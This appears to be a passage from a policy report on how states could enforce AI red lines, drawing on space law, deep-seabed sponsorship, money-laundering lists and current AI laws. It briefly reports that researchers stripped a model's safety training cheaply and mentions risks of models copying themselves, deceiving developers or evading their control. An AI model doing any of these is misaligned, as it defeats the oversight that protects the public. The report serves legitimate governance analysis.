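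Ordinary liability law covers some of the rest. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make a company liable if it substantially modifies someone else's product. But it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist alters a model and gives it away, and a business sells a medical assistant built on it, the business could have to pay for injuries, but the hobbyist would probably owe nothing under the directive.

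### Where a government can still act

The original trainer has the most control, and almost all of it comes before release. It can retrain the model as a hostile user would and test the result, as OpenAI did for biology and hacking before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained without texts relevant to biological weapons resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject afterwards, though they could still use such information if a user supplied it. Filtering is less promising against self-copying, because any good programmer has the same skills. After release, the trainer can publish a safer version, but users can keep running the old one.

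Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, and a country where a site has staff or servers can order it to do so. In early 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone posted the weights as a torrent, which users download from one another rather than from a central host. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the copies kept circulating. A takedown makes a file harder for casual users to find and makes it look less respectable, but people who know where else to look can still get it.

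The larger an open model is, the more its users depend on cloud companies. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up about 1,000 gigabytes, or the memory of 13 H100 chips. Few people own such a machine, so most who want to run the full model must rent one, and a provider that knows who its customers are can cut them off. But compression reduces the memory needed, and smaller models can run without a provider. A provider looking for unusually large jobs would also miss cheap modifications. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one rented chip and less than $200.

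Criminal law still applies to the final user, and it can cover possessing a file as well as using it. A bill the British government introduced in 2025 proposed up to five years in prison for possessing or supplying an AI model optimised to make sexual images of children. As with plague bacteria, a possession offence lets the police act before anyone is hurt. But they still need a tip or a seized computer, and one undetected user may be enough to cause the harm a red line is meant to prevent.

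Vermeer draws a similar lesson from the history of encryption and other technologies. Governments can control physical assets much more easily than non-physical ones, so he advises caution about repeating the encryption model for AI. This favours controls on chips and data centres when a dangerous system needs many of them. If it needs few, a treaty would have to regulate the decision to publish. Each party could have an obligation of result to maintain a working system of pre-release tests, and an obligation of conduct to limit the damage from copies that get out anyway.

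### Whether to restrict publication at all

Supporters of open weights have strong arguments. Outside researchers can examine a model's internals only if they have the weights, and much of the work on removing and strengthening safeguards depended on Llama and similar models. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records abroad, and a university in Kenya can adapt one to Swahili without asking a company in California. Governments of poorer countries already complain that export controls on biology keep them from useful technology, and they would probably say the same about a treaty that let only rich countries' companies decide who gets a capable model. Supporters can also appeal to liberty, because a state that can forbid people to publish a model can suppress one whose political answers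 officials dislike. China already requires public chatbots to follow its censorship rules.

The encryption controls are a reason for caution, because they weakened ordinary people's security while determined users got around them. But encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a red line would apply to systems that could harm people who never chose to use them.

The case against publishing the most dangerous models is that nobody can correct a mistake after release. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block requests that use it or switch the model off. Neither the company nor any government can withdraw an open model if someone discovers the same ability six months after release, perhaps by finding a better way to retrain it.

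Developers often answer that a release should be judged by how much it adds to what is already available. This test is sensible for one model, but it weakens with repeated use because each release raises the baseline for judging the next. The design of the 2025 American rule had the same flaw.

Most of the benefits of open models come from those that cross no plausible red line, so a narrow ban would preserve most of those benefits. Open models trail closed ones, and this delay could help governments draw the line. If closed developers must report a prohibited ability when they first see it, governments have perhaps a few months before somebody can publish an open model with the same ability. They would have to use that time to agree on a test and apply it to open developers in China as well as in the United States and Europe.

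## Stronger state accountability: space, the deep seabed and money laundering

Under the chemical and biological weapons conventions, a government that passes the right laws and enforces them with reasonable care has usually met its obligations, even if someone breaks those laws. Three other regimes hold states more accountable. States are directly responsible for what their companies do in outer space. A company that wants to mine the deep seabed needs a state to sponsor it. A state that tolerates money laundering may find foreign banks reluctant to deal with it, although it has broken no treaty.

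### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the law of outer space in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments. The United States, where AT&T paid NASA to launch its Telstar communications satellite in 1962, wanted to allow private companies too. They compromised by allowing companies to operate in space as long as a government took responsibility for them.

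This became Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Under the text published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. The next sentence, also reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate state.

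Ordinarily a company's conduct does not count as its government's. Bin Cheng, a founder of space law as an academic field, argued that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty reverses this for activities in space. Article IV forbids nuclear weapons in orbit. On Cheng's reading, if a company put one there, its state would be in breach even if the company had lied to a careful licensing office. Other lawyers think Article VI requires only due diligence, because it refers to states "assuring" that national activities comply. No court has decided the point. The wording favours Cheng, since it makes states responsible for the activities and, separately, for assuring compliance.

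The treaty does not define "national activities" or specify which state is the "appropriate" one when a company is incorporated in one country, has its control room in another and launches from a third. In practice, many spacefaring states require licences both for launches from their territory and for launches by their nationals elsewhere, so a company is more likely to need two licences than none.

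### Who pays when a satellite falls

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes launching states liable for damage. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the article does not require fault and that its text leaves its relationship to Article VI unclear. The Liability Convention of 1972 supplied the missing rules, which depend on where the damage happens.

If a space object injures someone on the ground or hits an aircraft in flight, the launching state is absolutely liable. The victim's government has to prove that the object caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. For damage to another state's satellite in space, the launching state is liable only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. The reasoning is that people on the ground gain nothing from the flight and cannot protect themselves, whereas satellite operators have chosen to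 take part in a risky activity.

A "launching state" is any state that launches an object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. Several states can therefore be liable for the same satellite, and the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The text on McGill University's *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* page extends this to collisions, so if two states' satellites collide and the wreckage injures people in a third state, both launching states are liable to the third. A government may have to pay for damage caused by a foreign company's satellite because the rocket took off from its soil, which gives it a good reason to ask what is on board.

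In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention (1972)* describes Canada's claim as the only time a state has invoked the Convention. The case involved a government's own satellite, so it is weak evidence that a government would pay for damage caused by a company's satellite.

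The fault rule has had less effect. In February 2009, a dead Russian military satellite collided with and destroyed a working satellite belonging to Iridium, an American company, over Siberia. Neither government made a formal claim. Fault would have been difficult to prove because states had not agreed on what a careful operator should do.

A treaty could make states absolutely liable for damage by their AI developers, which would avoid arguments about whether a regulator had been careful enough. But victims would still have to trace the damage to a particular developer. This could be harder than it was when a Soviet satellite crashed in Canada and searchers recovered pieces of its reactor. If several people have modified and copied a model before it causes harm, investigators may never establish whose version it was.

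### Licences and insurance

Governments that might have to pay for a company's accident have passed much of the cost on to the company. American law has required a licence for private launches since 1984. The FAA estimates the largest loss a launch could plausibly cause to outsiders, and the company must insure against it, up to $500 million. The government promises to pay claims above the insured amount, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, provided Congress approves the money.

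Britain's Outer Space Act 1986 originally required operators to reimburse the government without limit. Companies complained that this put them at a disadvantage, and since 2015 the government has capped the sum at €60 million for most missions. Taxpayers now bear part of the risk so that the companies will stay in Britain.

Article VI does not mention insurance, but liability led finance ministries to demand it, which gave insurers their own reasons to examine rockets and operators. The same could happen with AI, but only if somebody can estimate the losses. Engineers can calculate where debris from a failed rocket would land and how many people live there, whereas nobody can make a comparable estimate for a system that copies itself across the internet. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies.

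### Swarm Technologies launches without permission

In 2017 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate four experimental satellites. The FCC licenses the radio signals that satellites use, and a satellite that cannot communicate is of little use. Swarm's satellites were a quarter of the size of a standard small satellite, and the FCC dismissed the application because it feared that radar could not track them reliably enough for other operators to avoid them.

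Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket (Space.com, *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*). According to the FCC's order, the company admitted the launch only after the Commission had found out. The investigation also found unlicensed tests with weather balloons. In December 2018 Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan. Fortune (2018) reported that it also agreed to send the agency pre-launch reports for three years.

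The United States had arguably failed in its duty under Article VI, because an American company had operated in space without authorisation. No other state complained, and the satellites did no damage.

The FCC had refused Swarm permission, but the system failed because the people putting its satellites on the rocket did not check. Spaceflight, the American broker that had booked the launch, said its customers were responsible for getting licences. A rule forbidding launch companies to carry a satellite without seeing its licence would probably have stopped Swarm. The equivalent in an AI treaty would be a rule forbidding cloud companies to start a very large training run until the developer shows a licence for it.

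Michael O'Rielly, an FCC commissioner, thought the penalty was probably too small to deter others, though he expected the bad publicity to help. Swarm had a stronger reason to cooperate, because it needed the FCC's approval for the roughly 100 satellites it wanted to operate. It got that approval in 2019, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021. A US presentation published by the UN's space office, UNOOSA, lists only two other recent enforcement cases, against L3Harris in 2019 and DISH in 2023. DISH paid $150,000 for leaving an old satellite in the wrong orbit.

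National supervision of space companies works fairly well because the companies are few, need rockets and radio frequencies, and expect to need more licences. Frontier AI developers are similar because they depend on scarce equipment and release new models every few months, so an AI version of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty could make each state answerable for its developers. It is unlikely to work for individuals who modify downloaded models.

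Getting states to accept such a rule would be harder than applying it. When the superpowers took responsibility for private space companies in 1967, few such companies existed. The United States and China would now be taking responsibility for some of the most valuable companies in the world, whose systems are already in use.

### A sponsor for every seabed miner

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, treats the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which it calls the Area, as the common heritage of mankind. Mining companies are interested mainly in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

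Under the Convention, a company that wants to explore for deep-seabed minerals needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, a body with 170 members. It must also be sponsored by a state whose nationality it holds or whose nationals control it. Article 139, as quoted in the Centre for International Law's *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States* (2019), gives states "the responsibility to ensure" that their nationals' activities in the Area follow the rules.

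The contract is unusual in international law because it binds the company directly to an international body. The Authority can penalise the company, or suspend or end its contract, without waiting for a national prosecutor. It can do this partly because it deals with few companies. By July 2026 it had issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

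Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, agreed to sponsor Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) but could not have paid for a serious accident. In 2010 Nauru suggested that the Authority ask for a legal opinion on how much a sponsor might owe, and the Authority sent the request to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

### When a careful sponsor owes nothing

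The Chamber's eleven judges answered unanimously on 1 February 2011. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011) sets out two kinds of duty. A sponsoring state must make the "best possible efforts" to see that the company obeys its contract and the Convention, which is an obligation of conduct. It also has direct duties, such as assisting the Authority, taking precautions against uncertain risks and making sure victims can seek compensation.

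The judges said that a sponsoring state must have laws, regulations and administrative measures in force for as long as the contract lasts, and that its environmental rules must be at least as strict as the Authority's. Signing an agreement with the company is not enough. The standard of care rises with the risk of the activity and may change over time.

If a sponsored company's machine destroys an area of seabed that it should have left alone, the company is liable for the damage. The sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage. The judges said this causal link cannot be presumed. If the state took "all necessary and appropriate measures to secure effective compliance", it owes nothing for the company's breach, even if the company is bankrupt. This defence does not excuse a state that neglected its direct duties.

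A victim can therefore go without full compensation if a company was careless but the state that sponsored it took proper care. The judges acknowledged this gap and suggested a trust fund to fill it. Under the Liability Convention, by contrast, a state is liable for damage its satellite causes on the ground, even if it licensed the satellite carefully.

The seabed rule is probably the more useful model for AI. Under it, a government that takes the required measures is protected from liability, which makes a treaty easier to sign. Absolute liability would in theory give governments a stronger incentive to prevent harm, but a catastrophic AI failure could cause more damage than any state would or could pay for. Under either rule, it would be worth having a compensation fund that developers pay into before any harm occurs.

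Nauru's worry also raised the question of whether poor states should have lighter duties. The judges said that sponsors' duties apply equally to rich and poor states unless the rules provide otherwise. They explained in the full opinion, ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities* (2011), that companies from rich countries might otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get weaker supervision. They called such hosts sponsoring states "of convenience". They did not consider that a company might leave the treaty system altogether.

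### The Metals Company goes to Washington

NORI now belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that also owns Tonga Offshore Mining, which Tonga sponsors. Both subsidiaries have exploration contracts in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Neither can mine commercially, because the Authority has not finished the necessary rules, which it began drafting in 2014.

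The United States never joined the Convention, but its own Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 allows it to license mining in international waters. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up such licences. Five days later another subsidiary, The Metals Company USA, applied for one, according to the Authority's secretary-general in *Statement by Ms. Leticia Reis de Carvalho*. Much of the area it wants overlaps with areas its sister companies hold under contract from the Authority.

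The International Seabed Authority's *Media FAQs* (2025) maintains that commercial mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction violates international law unless the Authority has authorised it. The United States argues that a treaty's institutions cannot bind a state that stayed out, and that seabed mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas. Its argument is strong on the treaty itself, and would fail only if the common heritage principle has become customary law that also binds the United States. Many states assert that it has, which the United States has long denied. *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure*, an article on the law of the sea blog of the Norwegian university UiT, says only that such mining "may" break customary law.

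States that joined the Convention have clearer duties. Canada must ensure that its nationals take no part in unauthorised mining. The lawyer Coalter Lathrop told Duke Law (2026) that the United States has few suitable ships and almost none of the mining technology or processing capacity. The company therefore depends on partners in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Malta, Korea and Japan, which all belong to the Convention.

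The most important partner is Allseas, an offshore engineering group with operations in Switzerland and the Netherlands. It developed the *Hidden Gem*, the ship that would collect the nodules, and held 20 per cent of The Metals Company, according to Swissinfo. In a legal opinion commissioned by Greenpeace, Nollkaemper (2026) argues that the Netherlands must take reasonable measures to keep its companies out of such mining and must refuse to recognise claims to the minerals. Nollkaemper also argues that some of the Convention's rules are precise enough, and clearly enough addressed to companies, to bind Allseas directly under the Dutch constitution. If Dutch courts agreed, those rules could bind a company without a new statute. Rules of this kind would be worth including in an AI treaty, although they would work this way only in countries that give treaties direct effect.

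Leiden Law Blog's *How one Dutch company holds the key to deep sea mining* reports that the Dutch government has mostly watched so far and that Allseas's chief executive has suggested continuing under another country's flag.

Nauru has meanwhile changed its contract with the company. RNZ's *Nauru could earn millions after backing US deep sea mining pathway* (2025) quotes Duncan Currie, a lawyer for a coalition opposed to deep-sea mining, who says Nauru would receive between $265 million and $515 million under the new terms if mining goes ahead under American law. If he is right, the state that is supposed to keep NORI within the rules would earn a great deal from the parent company's decision to bypass them.

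### The Authority investigates its own contractors

The Authority has no contract with the American subsidiary, so it has questioned the sister companies that do have contracts. In July 2025 its Council asked for information from contractors at risk of breaching their obligations. In March 2026 the Authority asked NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining whether they had helped anyone to appropriate the seabed outside the Convention or shared data from their contracts. If it finds serious, persistent and wilful breaches, it can end the contracts.

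Both companies sued in June, in the first contentious cases to reach the Seabed Disputes Chamber. They said the Authority had singled them out without telling them why. On 18 July the judges refused to suspend the inquiry but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). Soon afterwards the Authority extended NORI's contract for five years, because the inquiry had not yet found anything against NORI.

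The judges have not yet ruled on the main dispute. Antsygina's *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* identifies the relationship between the sister companies as a central difficulty. NORI is legally separate from the American subsidiary, so it can say that it has done nothing in the United States. Judge Kittichaisaree observed in a declaration that the Chamber could later consider whether this misused separate legal personality to evade the treaty. An AI treaty should settle the point in advance by making a licence depend on the conduct of the whole corporate group.

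In August the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) found the American application complete and invited public comments (NOAA, *Deep Seabed Mining*, 2026). In September conservation groups sued over the agency's certification of an exploration application from the same company, saying the agency had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, and its shares rose 13 per cent that morning (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

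UiT lists several other seabed mining firms that have appeared in the United States since the old law came back into use, including a subsidiary of another Canadian company. Pecoraro and Shah (2026) blame regulatory delay as well as gaps in jurisdiction. The delay deserves some attention in designing an AI treaty, because a company that has waited more than a decade for rules has a better excuse for leaving than one that merely dislikes them.

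Sponsorship works as long as the company needs something that only the treaty system can give it. Seabed miners needed secure title to the nodules, but an American permit may now be an adequate substitute. AI developers need no international body's permission to train a model, so a treaty would have to create the need, for instance through trade restrictions like those in the chemical treaty. Members could also refuse to recognise models built outside the system, as they must refuse to recognise illegally mined minerals. This could block a foreign company's paid service, but not downloaded copies of its model.

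### The Financial Action Task Force

Nauru had charged for the use of its jurisdiction before. In the 1990s it licensed about 400 banks that had no staff or offices on the island, and Russia's central bank estimated that some $70 billion passed through them in 1998. The banks have since closed, largely because of the Financial Action Task Force, an organisation that has no founding treaty and cannot impose fines.

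The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in Paris in 1989. It has about 40 members and works with nine regional bodies, through which more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. These standards, known as the 40 Recommendations, are not legally binding. Under them, governments should make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, and place duties on private businesses. Banks must find out who their customers are and who really owns a company that opens an account, keep records, and report suspicious transactions. Casinos, estate agents, lawyers and accountants have similar duties for some of their work.

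The Recommendations are not a treaty, so members can change them at a meeting, without ratification. Members extended them to cryptocurrency businesses in 2018 and added detailed guidance in 2019.

The FATF checks its members by peer review, in which assessors from other countries score a member's laws against each of the 40 Recommendations. Since 2013 they have also scored effectiveness, using eleven outcomes such as whether the authorities convict launderers, confiscate their money and supervise banks properly. They spend about two weeks in the country interviewing officials and bankers, and ask for figures on investigations, convictions and seizures. The FATF's members then debate the draft report and adopt it by consensus. Neither the experts on Resolution 1540 nor the OPCW's staff test national laws in this way.

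### The grey list and the black list

A country with poor scores usually gets about a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF may put it on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list, and agree an action plan with its government. The worst cases go on the black list. The FATF asks its members to take extra precautions with transactions involving black-listed countries and, in extreme cases, to restrict them.

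In October 2025 the FATF's black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Its grey list had 20 entries, including Bolivia, Bulgaria, Haiti, Kenya, Lebanon, Monaco, Venezuela and Vietnam. South Africa, Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso came off the grey list at that month's meeting. The FATF revises both lists three times a year.

The FATF put Nauru on its first list in 2000 and called on its members to take countermeasures against it in 2001. Nauru abolished its shell banks, and the FATF removed it from the list in 2005. Pakistan went on the grey list in 2018. In 2020 its parliament passed more than a dozen laws to meet the FATF's demands, and a court convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism days before an FATF meeting. India and the United States accuse Saeed of planning the 2008 Mumbai attacks, and Pakistan had been under pressure to prosecute him for over a decade.

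Julia Morse, a political scientist, tested whether listing has such effects more generally in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She found that listed countries were more likely to criminalize terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standard. She attributes much of this to banks and investors, who treat the list as a warning about risk. If borrowing becomes more expensive, a government will hear from its finance ministry fairly quickly, whereas it may ignore criticism from other governments for years.

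In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to choose which other influences to control for, and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Foreign direct investment fell by 3 per cent of GDP, and portfolio investment by 2.9 per cent.

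These very large effects call for some caution, because countries often land on the list when they have other problems that scare investors, and no statistical method can remove the influence of all of those problems. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined international payment messages in 2016 and found a smaller effect. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. The exact size of the effect may not matter much to how a government behaves, as long as the government believes listing will be expensive.

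### Who gets listed

Most listed countries are poor or middle-income, and listing harms ordinary people as well as criminals. Banks can find it cheaper to drop a whole country or type of customer than to check each customer. In 2013 Barclays tried to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest Somali money-transfer company, over fears of money laundering, although many Somali families lived on the money that relatives sent through it. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial centres, and gave the least developed countries more time to improve before it lists them.

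Large powers face less risk of being listed. The FATF's 2016 review gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF never listed the country. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury stopped applying it to American companies. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but, as of October 2025, had not put it on either list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

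Critics also say that the reviews reward paperwork, and the FATF's own figures partly support this. In 2022 it reported that 76 per cent of assessed countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier, but that 97 per cent had low or moderate scores for preventing money laundering. By the usual estimates, governments confiscate less than 1 per cent of criminal proceeds. The reviews at least exposed this failure, which would not have shown up if assessors had only counted laws. Some governments have also used the rules as an excuse to harass charities and political opponents, and a treaty that required governments to police software would carry the same danger.

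The FATF has so much influence without a treaty because nearly every country needs access to foreign banks, and those banks fear large fines in New York and London. Advanced chips and cloud computing could play a similar role for AI. An international body could review how well each state supervises its developers, and suppliers could refuse to sell in states that received a bad report. The reviewers would need data to judge that supervision. Banks keep records of every payment, but few governments could currently list the large training runs in their territory, and a low number of prosecutions might mean either that developers were complying or that the state wasn't checking.

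Such a list could stop a developer from moving to a small, permissive state, much as the money-laundering list stopped Nauru from selling bank licences. It would put little pressure on the United States, where most of the chip designers and the largest cloud companies are based, and its pressure on China would weaken as Chinese chips improve.

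## AI laws and pledges in force: what developers are bound to now

The European Union, China and a few American states now have binding laws on AI developers, and the largest developers have signed several voluntary pledges. A government required to implement an AI red line could build on some of these laws and pledges, but very few of them forbid anything outright. No body like the Financial Action Task Force reviews how governments supervise AI developers, and most governments did little to supervise them before 2025.

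### What the European Union forbids

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer than any other existing law to a list of red lines. Article 5 originally banned eight practices, and the bans have applied since February 2025. Companies may not market systems that manipulate people into significant harm, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. They may not scrape images of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases, monitor the emotions of employees or pupils except for medical or safety reasons, or infer a person's race, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data. The Act also bans social scoring and predicting crimes from a personality profile alone. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person.

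Two more prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that they cover AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. In early January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised pictures of real people on a large scale. The European Parliament and the member states were already considering an amendment to the AI Act. They added the bans to it and signed it on 8 July. Less than a year passed between the scandal and an enforceable prohibition, which suggests that legislators can ban an AI use quickly when nearly everyone already finds it repugnant.

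The same amendment postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU fast-tracked the amendment so the delay would take effect before the old deadline of 2 August 2026.

The new bans carry the Act's highest penalties, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* notes. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. National authorities handle most enforcement, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them.

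Article 5 applies to a company anywhere in the world if it sells its system in the EU or if people there use the system's output. A state could copy this approach almost unchanged to write a red line on AI uses into law. The approach would suit a red line on AI behaviours less well, because Article 5 prohibits selling a system, putting it into service or using it, but not building one. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. A company could therefore train a self-copying system in Munich without breaching Article 5, although the danger might begin during training.

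The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. A developer working for a defence ministry could therefore fall outside the prohibition, as with Resolution 1540.

### Europe's duties on general-purpose models

The AI Act mostly requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to test, document and report. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces them.

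A code of practice published in July 2025 explains what these duties involve. It lists four risks that developers must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers define levels of risk for their own models, decide which levels are acceptable, and commit not to proceed if the risk is too high. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

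The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The European Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal would be the most useful of the Western rules for enforcing a red line, because the Commission could act before anyone was hurt. But it has to show that the particular model poses a serious risk at EU level, whereas under a red line it would only have to show that the model had the forbidden ability.

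### Three American state laws

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes one and that Congress is at an impasse. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers" above a computing threshold, but most of its duties fall on large developers, which also exceed a revenue threshold. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and will address catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The risk must arise in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's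 control.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. These summaries matter because the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell.

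Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, which apply only to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework, so the promises in that document are enforceable. But the company writes the framework, and can later weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

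The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department may be a good choice because bank regulators are used to examining secretive and well-paid businesses.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, which no other state requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Neither California nor New York requires an outsider to check what a developer reports. Such audits would help a government that had to show other countries it was enforcing a red line.

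These three laws ban no model or ability, so they could not by themselves fulfil an American promise to prohibit something. They also may not last, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress has tried several times to override them.

### China's approval before launch

China regulates AI services mainly through the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must not generate content that endangers national security, incites subversion or promotes terrorism. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch, and several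 hundred services have done so.

A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and show that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of those the testers draw from it. Political content is first on the standard's list of risks.

Providers who break the rules face penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The highest fine under the Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, is 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Violations involving personal information can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. The authorities can also suspend a service, which a large company probably fears more.

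The Chinese government can therefore stop a public launch in advance, which no American state can do. If it agreed to a red line on self-copying systems, it could add a test for self-copying to its existing approval process. That test would still miss models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, because the Measures exempt them. Other governments would also have trouble telling whether the censors had really tested for self-copying or had only checked what the model said about the Communist Party.

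The EU could fine a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion up to about $2.1 billion for a prohibited practice and up to about $900 million for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. New York could fine the same company $3 million for a repeated violation, roughly an hour's revenue. A fine that small will not deter a company from building a system it expects to be worth billions, though a public lawsuit by an attorney general might.

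### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI in general. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

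The Convention requires parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, privacy and equality, and that people harmed by such systems have a remedy. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. During the negotiations, the United States resisted applying them to all other companies, which led to a compromise in Article 3. Each party must "address" the risks from private actors, either by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures" that fit the Convention's purpose. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

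The declaration at least requires a government to say publicly how it will deal with companies, and to describe any "other appropriate measures" it chooses. But two parties to the treaty could still put very different burdens on competing developers. This is tolerable for a general commitment to human rights, and it may have been necessary to secure American participation. A red line would be much less effective if parties had the same latitude, since developers could move to whichever party had chosen the weaker measures.

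Parties need not apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still comply with international law. The Convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Article 16 comes closest to a red line. It requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or a ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but a party that makes the assessment can comply without banning anything.

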